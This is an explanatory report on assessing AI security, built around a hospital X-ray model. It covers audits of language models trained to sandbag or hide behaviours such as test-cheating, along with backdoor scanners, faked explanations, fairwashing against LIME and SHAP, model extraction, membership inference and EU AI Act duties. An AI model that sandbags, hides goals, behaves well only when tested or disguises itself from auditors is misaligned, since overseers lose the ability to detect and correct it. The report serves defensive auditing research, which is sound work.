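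The probes worked better than studying the answers. They correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors had trouble interpreting and checking their readings. The team then had another 80 person-hours, in which it could also retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Retraining was therefore more useful as a control to remove sandbagging than as evidence of which models were sandbagging.

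To compare tools systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can start each investigation afresh. They gave each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

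The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. This tool used a helper model to write many different openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or altered a model's internals helped the agent only with some models. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training in not confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models that had received the stronger training in not confessing, the agent did nearly four percentage points worse with these tools than without them.

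An interpretability tool can reveal a useful clue that the investigator then fails to use. In one case, an AI agent was looking for a model's hidden behaviour, which was cheating on programming tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed quite clearly to programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never made the connection. In another case, features about AI regulation helped the agent discover a model's bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. With either of two tools that used only the model's text, the agent discovered the bias in 15 of 16 runs. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable investigator might get more out of the same features.

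Training data seem to matter a good deal here, even when the auditor never sees them. One model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The agent rarely noticed this until it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training examples. Microsoft's scanner also depends on leaked training text. Both methods recover indirectly what an assessor could read in good data records.

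There is still a case for looking inside models, because their behaviour is becoming less reliable as evidence. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that a model that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

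### Explanations for the people who use the model

None of the successes so far came from heat maps, the kind of explanation that the hospital's doctors see. A heat map can highlight the attacker's square only on an X-ray that contains it. Before the attack, no X-ray in the hospital does, so an assessor could look at thousands of heat maps without seeing anything wrong. Trigger inversion can work without such an X-ray because it creates the suspicious image itself.

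The mathematics behind heat maps can still be useful to an assessor. One common method gives each part of the input an importance score:

importance = value of the input × how fast the model's error changes with that input

A TrojAI team at Boston University computed such scores for many clean and backdoored models and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. On models that screen PDF files for malware, the AUC reached 0.99. The gain came from a program that compared explanations across whole models, rather than from a person who found one of them enlightening. The team adds that this may not work for tasks such as object detection, where a trigger often leaves no clear mark in the scores. (Attackers can also manipulate explanations, which is a separate problem.)

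People did take part in a 2024 competition that Reese and colleagues describe. Its organisers had planted backdoors in an image classifier, so that, for example, a picture of a clownfish made it report an albatross. Competitors reconstructed the triggers as pictures, and 100 survey participants tried to identify each one from a list of eight options. One TrojAI team used image-generating AI to make its reconstructions look more natural, and came second. For the 12 triggers that competitors knew about in advance, its results ranged widely:

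| Trigger | Participants who recognised it |
|---|---|
| Clownfish | 92% |
| Sandwich | 88% |
| Green star | 45% |
| Strawberry | 17% |
| Elephant-skin texture | 5% |
| Apple | 3% |

The average over all 12 was about 45%, well above the 12.5% that guessing would give. But participants did worse than guessing on the apple and the two worst textures, so those pictures misled them. The task was also easier than an assessor's job. Every picture came from a model with a backdoor, and participants only had to name what they saw, not decide whether the model was safe. The survey did not compare their judgement with and without the pictures. AuditBench did make that comparison, though with an AI agent as the auditor, and found that extra information about a model can make an auditor perform worse.

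### How interpretable is interpretable enough?

Most of these gains depend more on access to a model than on understanding it. Weight analysis produces a number but doesn't show how the model interprets an X-ray. BAIT needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words. A hospital could therefore have a model scanned even if no doctor understands how it works, provided the supplier shares the parameters or allows enough queries.

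Interpretability may help more with prevention. Anyone reading a scoring rule based on five visible signs would notice if an attacker added a sixth. Similarly, Reese and colleagues observed that networks much larger than a simple task requires gave attackers more room to hide a backdoor. Choosing a small, readable model is a sensible security measure when it does the job as well as a larger one. Before switching to such a model for reading X-rays, the hospital would have to show that patients would be no worse off.

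Neither argument gives an assessor a pass mark. The closest thing to one in these exercises is the rule for winning the sandbagging game outright. The auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless one was, and a referee had to rate the legibility of their evidence at least 4 out of 7. The legibility score measures how well the auditors explained their case, not how interpretable the model was. BAIT flagged models that scored above 0.9, but that threshold would mean nothing for another scanner.

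For a security assessment, it makes more sense to set the threshold for the inspection than for the model. The supplier of the triage software could plant known backdoors in some copies of its model, leave others clean, and shuffle them. The assessor would then run a scanner on the copies and record how many backdoors it finds, for triggers of several sizes and strengths, and how many clean copies it flags. If it finds 45 out of 50 backdoors and flags 2 out of 50 clean copies, the hospital knows roughly how much to trust a clean scan of the real model, even if nobody can say how the model recognises pneumonia.

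## Can explanations be attacked, or give away what security protects?

An assessor who treats an explanation as evidence has to consider whether somebody faked it. An outsider can also learn more from a genuine explanation than the hospital meant to reveal. Most research on both problems concerns feature attribution, which gives each part of an input, such as a region of an X-ray or an answer on a loan form, a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. The hospital's heat map is a feature attribution with the numbers drawn as colours.

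### Tampering with a heat map

An attacker can tamper with the input, the model or the program that produces the explanation, according to Pachl, Langer and colleagues in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of more than 70 publications. In their medical example, an attacker slightly alters a CT scan so that the model's diagnosis stays the same but the explanation highlights a different region. A radiologist who trusts the explanation may then take a biopsy from the wrong place.

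Very small changes can do this because many heat maps show the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that in ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, the score consists of straight pieces joined together. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the joins. Suppose the score rises by 1 per unit of a pixel's brightness below 5, and by 4 per unit above 5. Moving the brightness from 4.99 to 5.01 raises the score by only 0.05 but quadruples the pixel's importance. The attacker looks for a tiny change to the whole image that crosses many joins at once.

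The same idea works on sound. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, made inaudible changes to recordings that distorted deepfake detectors' heat maps without changing the detectors' verdicts.

Pachl and colleagues point out that most of these attacks assume the attacker knows the model's design, its parameters and the explanation method. A supplier or an insider might know all that, but a stranger probably wouldn't. Somebody with that much knowledge could often attack the score itself, and might also manipulate the heat map to hide that attack. For example, if an attacker has made the model miss a tumour, a plausible map may stop the radiologist from looking twice. Only a few of the works in the survey consider attacks on both the score and the map.

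### A biased model with innocent explanations

The supplier may also have something to hide. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a racist model but has to let a regulator query it first. The regulator examines it with LIME or SHAP, two popular attribution methods that don't need access to the model's internals. Both make many altered copies of a case and use the changes in the model's output to work out which features mattered.

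The weakness is that many of the altered copies look unlike any real case. One might describe a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in prison. Slack and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to recognise such copies, and built it into a model with two parts:

output = the biased model's answer if the case looks real, and a harmless model's answer otherwise

LIME and SHAP then mostly describe the harmless part. A carmaker could cheat in a similar way with software that detects an emissions test and runs the engine more cleanly during it.

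One of the tests used the records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and a biased model that predicted reoffending purely from race. Slack and colleagues made one disguise to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP. With a single harmless feature as the decoy, LIME ranked the decoy above race for every defendant in the test set. The disguise against SHAP removed race from first place for 84% of them. The model disguised against SHAP agreed with the original on only 91% of real cases, while the one disguised against LIME agreed on all of them.

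The other 16% would help a careful auditor. If each case gives an independent chance, an auditor who looks at SHAP explanations for 20 defendants has about a 97% chance of seeing race in first place at least once:

1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 0.97

If a model is built to fool LIME, checking more cases with LIME wouldn't help, but switching to another method would, because such models didn't fool SHAP. An auditor who must rely on these tools should therefore use several and not tell the supplier in advance which ones.

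*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and tests a measure called AXE. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones, but an auditor who uses it to compare explanations still needs a correct one among them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a newer attack that makes LIME sample different altered copies for auditors and for the people the model judges.

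Fairwashing means presenting a model as fairer than it is. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nobody can rule it out completely in general. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible when the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model directly, even if everyone can see the model's predictions.

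A company can even mislead people without faking anything. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the result, such as a higher income that would have secured a loan. Often, several different changes would have worked, so the company can choose one that doesn't mention sex or race. Because the explanation is true and nobody has altered any file, a security tester who looked only for tampering would find nothing.

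### What a true explanation gives away

True explanations can make a model easier to copy. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, called the intercept:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The gradient of f with respect to an input is that input's weight. So if the owner offers gradients as explanations, one explanation reveals all d weights.

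Someone who sees only a linear model's predictions needs d + 1 queries to recover it, where d is the number of inputs, because the model has d weights and an intercept. For example, f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ + 5 takes four queries. Entering (0, 0, 0) returns the intercept, 5. Entering (1, 0, 0) returns 7, so the first weight is 7 − 5 = 2, and two more queries give the other weights. If each query also returns a gradient explanation, one query is enough, because the explanation gives the weights (2, −1, 4) and the prediction for the same input then gives the intercept.

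*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) starts from a linear model without an intercept and extends the result to networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, and the gradient is the sum of contributions from the units that are on. Someone copying the network moves along a line through the space of possible inputs until the gradient jumps, which happens when a unit switches on or off. The size and direction of the jump reveal that unit's weights, apart from a sign that a later step recovers. Under the proof's assumptions, copying a network with h hidden units takes on the order of h log h gradient queries, regardless of the number of input features, d. With predictions alone, the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to d × h.

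They also tried to copy larger networks by training a new model to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original. On handwritten digits, the copy of one network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For two bigger networks that classify photographs, gradients cut the number of queries only about tenfold. When the attacker guessed the wrong type of network, the gradients sometimes helped very little.

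*SoK*, a survey by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), compares 25 studies that use explanations to attack a model or the people in its data. MEGEX, a later method for copying models, needs no data from the original task. With gradient explanations, it needed 2.5 million queries to reach the same accuracy as a method that needed 20 million without them. Still, 2.5 million queries to a hospital's triage tool would be hard to overlook. LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels contained too little information to help copy an image model.

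These results make the hospital's heat maps less alarming than the linear example suggests. Milli and colleagues' copier received the exact gradient for every pixel, whereas the doctors see a coloured overlay. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, and that the danger depends on whether the explanation preserves the information an attack needs.

Simple models are the easiest to copy this way. Oksuz and colleagues report recovering linear classifiers and decision trees exactly from counterfactual explanations, in some settings with so few queries that the attack could pass for ordinary use. This slightly weakens the security case for choosing a small, readable model, because an attacker might reconstruct it completely. But if the model is a scoring rule that the hospital publishes anyway, copying it reveals nothing secret.

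### What explanations reveal about patients

For patients, membership inference is a bigger worry than copying. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested whether explanations make it easier. Half of the attacker's records had been in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker looked at how much the attribution numbers varied within each explanation. Training tends to push the boundary between classes away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples affect the model's output less and their attributions vary less.

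The attack did better than guessing on two datasets, one of shopping habits and one of hospital stays in Texas. It did no better than guessing on two collections of photographs, on census records or on records of diabetic patients. The model for the Texas data was right 98% of the time on its training examples and 52% of the time on new ones, a sign of overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely). The census model scored 85% on both training and new examples. The photograph models also overfitted, but the attack failed on them because the attributions varied too much from one picture to the next for the attacker to see a pattern.

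The experiments also show that an explanation may add little. When Shokri and colleagues gave an attacker both predictions and explanations, the attack did only as well as with the better of the two alone. Explanations therefore matter most when a service hides its detailed scores and returns just a label with an explanation, because the explanation may then reveal much of what the owner tried to hide.

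Explanations that show the training examples that most influenced an output leak far more. In some tests, an attacker who kept querying such a tool could recover almost the whole training set. People from minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence. If the hospital's software displayed "similar cases" from its training data next to each X-ray, an assessor would need to look into that first.

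Later attacks have succeeded on images. Oksuz and colleagues describe one by Liu and others that hides the regions an explanation marks as important and tracks how the model's confidence falls. It reached an AUC of about 0.92. At a setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members, it found 2.2% to 3.7% of members, the images in the training set. If those rates held for X-rays, and an attacker had 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack would flag 22 to 37 members and about one non-member. With 100,000 non-members, it would flag about 100 of them, so most of the images it flagged would be non-members. Part of the attack's success did not depend on explanations, because a version that hid regions without using one also did much better than older attacks.

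Explanations can also expose a patient whose X-ray was never in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and others on explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first submits made-up records to learn how inputs relate to SHAP-style scores, then obtains the scores for another person and infers that person's data from them. For images, a heat map can help an attacker reconstruct the original picture. This hardly matters inside the hospital, where anyone who can open the map can probably open the X-ray, but it would if staff assumed the map was harmless and emailed it to someone who had no right to see the X-ray.

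### Defences that interfere with one another

Fixing one of these problems can affect another. In a further survey, *SoK*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) mapped how defences for security, privacy, fairness and explainability raise or lower risks that they were not designed to address. They also tested experimentally some interactions that they expected but nobody had measured. *Amulet* (2025) builds on this work with a software library for measuring such side effects. It summarises the main causes they identified as overfitting and memorisation. For instance, a defence that makes a model memorise more of its training data also makes it easier to find out whose records were in that data.

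Examples of such side effects come from *Amulet* and from the work of Oksuz, Shokri, Milli and their colleagues:

| Measure | Intended benefit | Side effect or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training on doctored inputs | The model resists evasion | Can increase privacy and fairness risks |
| Training with differential privacy | Limits what the model reveals about any training record | Can make the model less accurate and its explanations worse |
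| Adding noise to the model's scores | Hinders membership inference from scores | Membership inference from explanations still works |
| Giving raw gradients as explanations | People can see what affected an output | Makes the model cheaper to copy |
| Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input | Produces a cleaner heat map, and hinders membership inference | May describe the model less faithfully, and may not hinder copying |

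SmoothGrad, the last of these measures, can protect one party but not another. Shokri and colleagues' attacker did no better than guessing when given SmoothGrad explanations, but Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between using SmoothGrad and raw gradients to copy models. A hospital that switched to SmoothGrad might protect its patients while doing nothing for its supplier. Similarly, differential privacy protects patients in the training data but not a new patient whose explanation is stolen.

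There are better compromises than the table suggests. *DeepLeak* (2026) tests ways of hardening explanations against membership inference. Oksuz and colleagues report that clipping, masking and adding noise to the attributions cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. But the same changes may not prevent attackers from copying the model. In another experiment, perturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of copied models by less than one percentage point.

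*Amulet* notes that there is still no comprehensive evaluation of all the factors behind such interactions, so an assessor can't look up the net effect of a set of defences. The hospital would have to test its system with every measure switched on. If its security team added differential privacy after the doctors had approved the heat maps, the doctors would need to review them again.

### BSI's doubts about explanations in assessments

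A third survey, Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK*, observes that progress in explanation methods has raised hopes of using them to uncover attacks such as backdoors. Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) is sceptical about using them in assessments. Its white paper on post-hoc explanations, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), accepts that they help researchers discover things and companies improve models. But it concludes that their limitations make secure and reliable use in assessment procedures "questionable". BSI particularly wanted to warn experts on the committees working out how to apply the EU's AI Act.

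Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a short report on the white paper, mentions manipulation and the disagreement problem among the difficulties. Disagreement arises when two respectable methods give different attributions for the same output. In an assessment, the supplier gains from a good result and can submit whichever explanation looks better. Disagreement need not be a problem for a developer who is looking for ideas about what to fix.

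BSI's conclusion can be reconciled with the view of Berghoff and colleagues, from the same office, that assessments should cover interpretability. They wanted people to understand why a model makes its predictions, and in the white paper BSI questions one way of getting that understanding. BSI's doubts don't automatically apply to backdoor scanners that examine a model's parameters, though those scanners have their own weaknesses.

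Assessors have much more reason to distrust an explanation that makes a model look good than one that makes it look bad. A supplier who wants to pass has a reason to fake a heat map that highlights the lungs, but not one that highlights a mark in the corner. A map that highlights the corner is therefore still a reason to investigate. Even a thousand maps that highlight the lungs are much weaker evidence, because a disguised model might produce them too. Assessors can use explanations to question a model, but they should be reluctant to pass a model because of them.

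### What follows from the attacks?

Explanation methods need security testing wherever somebody acts on the explanation. If a radiologist uses a heat map to choose where to take a biopsy, a false map can harm the patient even if the diagnosis is correct. The hospital would test any other output that could harm a patient. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) lists resistance to manipulation as a desirable property of an explanation method, along with stability, which means that similar inputs get similar explanations.

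The tester could search for tiny changes to an X-ray that shift the heat map but barely change the score. The tester could also check whether the model behaves differently on the artificial images that explanation methods generate, and whether anyone has altered the explanation software. For a map that only a developer uses to find bugs, the first test would probably be a waste of money.

Explanations can also be part of a security control. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), co-written by BSI staff, treats human oversight as a target for attack. If a doctor is supposed to use the heat map to notice when the triage model goes wrong, an attacker who fakes the map disables that safeguard. An assessor who counts on the doctor as a control has to test the map too.

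Explainability does not become a security property just because attackers can fake explanations or extract confidential information from them. People can attack a hospital's payroll system, so security testers should examine it, but that doesn't make fair pay a security goal. The existing security goals already cover these attacks, since a faked heat map is a failure of integrity and a leak through a genuine one is a failure of confidentiality.

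The fact that explainability makes leaks easier also doesn't rule it out as a security goal. Availability does too, since nobody can steal data from a computer that is switched off, and it is one of the three traditional security goals. A better test is to ask what would happen if the hospital deleted its heat maps. Every attack that depends on displaying them would stop, and the security tester could close the case, but the doctors would still need reasons for the scores.

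### Different access for different people

To limit leaks, a hospital could vary how much detail each group sees in an explanation. An auditor could examine the model's parameters and exact attributions on a secure computer, a doctor could see a coarse heat map, and a patient could get reasons in words, with more detail where the law requires it. The public could read how the hospital tested the system. According to Oksuz and colleagues, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends role-based access to explanations, limits on queries, and monitoring.

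This arrangement helps prevent manipulation as well as leaks. The fairwashing proof applies to auditors who depend on post-hoc explanations, but an auditor with access to the model can inspect it directly. Auditors therefore need more access than the public to get reliable evidence. The public can manage with less, which helps protect confidentiality.

Attackers can still get around tiered access. Anyone who can query the model for exact scores can estimate a gradient without being shown one, by changing each input slightly and recording how the score changes. That takes d + 1 queries, as in the linear example. For an X-ray with a million pixels, a single heat map takes about a million queries, so withholding the map makes the attack harder, and limiting queries makes it harder still. An attacker might get a rougher explanation with fewer queries by training a substitute model and explaining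 that instead.

Role-based access also fails if somebody passes an explanation on. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data by encrypting them, limiting how long they are kept, and recording who opens them. A simplified model that the supplier publishes to explain the real one is harder to control, because nobody can recall it after release. It can also reveal more than the original about whose data was used in training. Auditors are a risk too because they hold the most revealing material, so the hospital needs to control what they take away.

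The patient and the doctor can't check the lower tiers themselves, so they depend on the auditor to confirm that the heat maps in the clinic come from the model the auditor inspected. The trick of showing auditors and affected people different explanations exploits this dependence. To guard against it, the auditor could compare a hash of the model in use with a hash of the inspected one. The auditor could also collect a random sample of the maps doctors received and recompute them from the same X-rays with the same settings.

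## Where does European law draw the line, and what does a security certificate then prove?

An auditor who recomputes heat maps and compares hashes checks explanations and security in the same visit, but the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate legal duties for each. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk AI systems. The hospital's triage model would almost certainly be one, because software that helps to diagnose patients is normally a medical device in the EU, and the AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to approve the device.

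### One model, several duties

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts most duties on the provider, here the company that developed the triage model, and some on the deployer, here the hospital. Article 10 covers data and data governance, including how the provider collects, labels, cleans and checks its data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for their purpose. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that this applies to the labels too (copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

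Article 10 therefore covers the wrong labels, the already treated patients and the shortage of younger patients in the public X-ray collections. But the Act sets no maximum error rate. A provider with 3% of its labels wrong could argue that this was the best possible, since competent radiologists disagree about many X-rays. The argument would be much weaker if the provider had never asked a radiologist to look at the X-rays.

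Explainability comes under Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", any features that help to explain the output. A provider must therefore describe a heat map if its system has one, but the article does not clearly oblige it to build one. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and overrule it. If the clinic were in the EU, the Singapore doctor who could not decide what a heat map with many marks meant would have a complaint under both articles.

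The patient's position is weaker. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but only if the system is used for a purpose listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. That list doesn't cover a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient with pneumonia who was left waiting would probably have to rely on other laws.

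Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page shows. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include a badly calibrated scanner. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, would cover doctored X-rays, because it requires resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

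In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read this as a division by intent, where robustness covers unintentional causes and cybersecurity covers intentional ones. Siva Kumar and colleagues sorted machine learning failures in much the same way.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left Articles 13 to 15 unchanged. One of the new recitals lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attacks and lack of transparency as different risks that the Act addresses. A recital in the original Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also lists the quality of data sets, transparency, human oversight, and "robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity" as separate items.

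Official interpretations of the law mostly follow this division. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published separate guides on data governance, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, analysed the cybersecurity requirement in 2023, when the Act was still a draft. It concluded that the requirement applies to the whole AI system, not just the model, and that providers should start with a security risk assessment. It also warned that nobody yet knows how to fully secure some kinds of model, so the rest of the system may have to make up for their weaknesses.

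Under the Joint Research Centre's interpretation, a doctor who reviews every X-ray could help make the triage system secure, even though Article 14 requires human oversight for reasons beyond security.

### Data poisoning and "model flaws"

The separation is incomplete, because Article 15(5) also requires providers to have measures, where appropriate, against AI-specific problems: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

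Because training data can be poisoned, it is a matter for cybersecurity as well as for Article 10. If the provider pays a radiologist to recheck a sample of labels, it can use the results to estimate the error rate under Article 10. It can also count the recheck as one of its controls under Article 15(5), though a weak one against a few planted images.

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are turning Article 15(5) into a technical standard, prEN 18282. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines cybersecurity for AI systems as the activities needed to make a system resilient against "malicious third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities. Under its second principle, the standard does not replace requirements on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights. This scope is close to ENISA's narrow one.

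The word "malicious" comes from a recital, but Article 15(5) itself uses "unauthorised". The two words don't always cover the same people. The supplier's employee who slipped 30 X-rays with a corner square into a delivery was malicious but had permission to send X-rays. A student who breaks into the training server to correct labels that look wrong is unauthorised but hardly malicious. An assessor should want to stop both, and the drafters probably did not intend a difference, since the draft's introduction also uses "unauthorized".

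The draft's definition of integrity creates a larger inconsistency. The draft copies "accuracy and completeness" from ISO/IEC 27000 and defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. Taken literally, these definitions make an annotator's accidental mislabelling a cybersecurity incident, even though no malicious third party was involved. An assessor would presumably follow the second principle and leave the error to the people responsible for data quality. The drafters could remove the inconsistency by defining integrity as protection against tampering.

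"Model flaws" is harder to interpret because it is the only item on the Act's list that doesn't involve an attack. A model that learned from wrong labels has a flaw in the ordinary sense. If every flaw counts, the hospital's model fails on cybersecurity even without an attacker, and Article 15(5) duplicates much of Article 10 and the rest of Article 15. Courts tend to avoid readings that make other provisions redundant. The opening sentence of Article 15(5) also weighs against this reading, since it is about third parties who exploit vulnerabilities.

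The draft standard does not settle whether "model flaws" covers only flaws that an attacker exploits. Its introduction lists the "exploitation of model flaws" among the threats to AI systems, which requires an attacker, but its scope statement repeats the Act's term "model flaws" without mentioning exploitation. It has a clause on measures against model flaws, separate from those on poisoning and evasion. Its clause on tests refers to "model or algorithm exploitation", which again suggests that the drafters had attackers in mind.

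Article 15(5) seems most sensibly read as covering any flaw an attacker could exploit, however it arose. The model's weakness on very pale X-rays would then be a cybersecurity matter, even though a faulty scanner caused it. 3,000 scattered labelling mistakes would stay under Article 10 and the accuracy requirement.

This reading still leaves difficult cases. If the model does worse for patients under 40, an attacker can't easily make a 60-year-old's chest look like a 30-year-old's. But someone who wanted a particular young patient to be overlooked would benefit from the model's weakness without tampering with anything. No third party would have altered the system's output, so Article 15(5) probably wouldn't apply. This reading also means that a security assessor has to learn about unintentional faults in the data before deciding which are exploitable.

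### How a certificate counts under the Act

The boundary matters legally because Article 42 creates presumptions of conformity, meaning that authorities must treat a system as meeting a requirement unless somebody shows otherwise. Under Article 42(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it has a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme. A statement of conformity, in which the maker vouches for its own product under such a scheme, can have the same effect.

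The presumption holds only "in so far as" the certificate covers the requirements in question. It also does not affect the requirements on robustness and accuracy, according to the relevant recital in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya. A cybersecurity certificate therefore creates a presumption only for cybersecurity, although the same article also covers robustness and accuracy.

The certification schemes come from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity more broadly than the AI Act does. It covers any circumstance or event that could damage or disrupt a computer system, so a power cut or a botched update can count as well as an attack. Nolte and colleagues see a conflict because the AI Act treats attacks separately from accidental failures, yet accepts certificates issued under a law that groups them together.

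For example, evaluators under such a scheme might test whether the triage system recovers properly after a power cut. The Cybersecurity Act treats this as a cybersecurity test, but the AI Act treats it as a matter of robustness, so passing it creates no presumption that the system meets the AI Act's robustness requirement. The provider would have to submit the same results again as ordinary evidence. This duplicates paperwork, but the two limits in Article 42(2) and its recital seem to prevent more serious problems.

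The question is largely theoretical for now, because as of early 2026 there was no certification scheme for AI systems under the Cybersecurity Act. The first scheme under the Act, EUCC, certifies information technology products such as chips and smart cards. It could certify some of the hardware that the triage software runs on, but that would cover little of what Article 15(5) requires.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act to replace the 2019 one. The AI Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still referred to the 2019 version. A broader or narrower definition of cybersecurity in the replacement might change what future certificates cover, but Article 42(2) of the AI Act would still give them effect only for the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

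### A certificate for the X-ray model

Suppose that an EU scheme for AI did exist, and that the triage model's provider obtained a certificate at the "substantial" level of assurance. The evaluators checked who could change the training data and whether anyone would notice. They planted backdoors in copies of the model to find out how many the provider's scanner would catch, altered X-rays slightly to see how far the scores moved, and attempted membership inference. The certificate would then help with some of the hospital's questions:

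| What the hospital wants to know | Does the certificate create a presumption? | Where the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Is the training data protected against tampering? | Yes | Article 15(5) |
| Does the model resist slightly doctored X-rays? | Yes | Article 15(5) |
| Is it hard to find out whose X-rays were used in training? | Yes | Article 15(5) |
| Can the model cope with a badly set scanner? | No | Article 15(4) |
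| Is the model accurate enough, and are the declared figures right? | No | Article 15(1) and (3) |
| Are the labels correct? | No | Article 10 |
| Do the data include enough patients under 40? | No | Article 10 |
| Can doctors interpret the scores? | No | Articles 13 and 14 |

A "no" means that the provider needs other evidence, not that the model fails. The evaluators' files may contain some of that evidence, such as a reliable figure for the model's errors when it isn't under attack.

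Each "yes" depends on what the evaluators tested. If they had skipped membership inference, the presumption would not extend to it, and the provider would have to show separately that the model protects patients' records. The certificate also describes the model the evaluators examined. If the provider retrains it on new X-rays, which an attacker could have poisoned, the scheme's rules would determine whether the certificate carries over.

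A presumption can also be challenged. If an outside researcher showed that a small square in the corner of an X-ray always produced a low score, the provider could not rebut the finding by pointing to its certificate.

Article 42(1) has a separate presumption for data, but it covers only Article 10(4), which requires data to suit the setting where people will use the system. If a provider trains and tests a system on data that reflect that setting, authorities must presume that it meets this requirement. A provider that collected all 100,000 X-rays from the hospital itself but mislabelled 40,000 of them could still benefit from the presumption, because the patients, scanners and clinical routines would match that setting. The system would still fail Article 10(3), which covers errors in the data.

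The hospital's managers could therefore conclude from the certificate that the model had passed stated tests against stated attacks, but not that it was fit to rank patients. To judge that, they would also need the results of the conformity assessment, which covers the Act's other requirements as well as security.

For a medical device, this assessment is part of the approval under medical device law, and an outside assessor called a notified body usually carries it out. The Omnibus sets out codes that authorities will use to record which AI systems each notified body may assess. The codes are for product laws and types of technology. One covers medical devices, for instance, and another covers AI that processes images and video. There is no code for cybersecurity or data quality, so the same body can judge the labels, the heat maps and the defences against attack. The Act separates the duties,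 then, without requiring separate assessors. (Whether one body can be competent in all of them is another matter.)

### If data quality or explainability counted as cybersecurity

If a court decided that "model flaws" includes every flaw caused by bad data, wrong labels would breach Article 15(5) as well as Article 10. A certificate could cover the provider's added duty under Article 15(5), but the provider would still have to show compliance with Article 10 separately, because Article 42(2) doesn't extend to that article.

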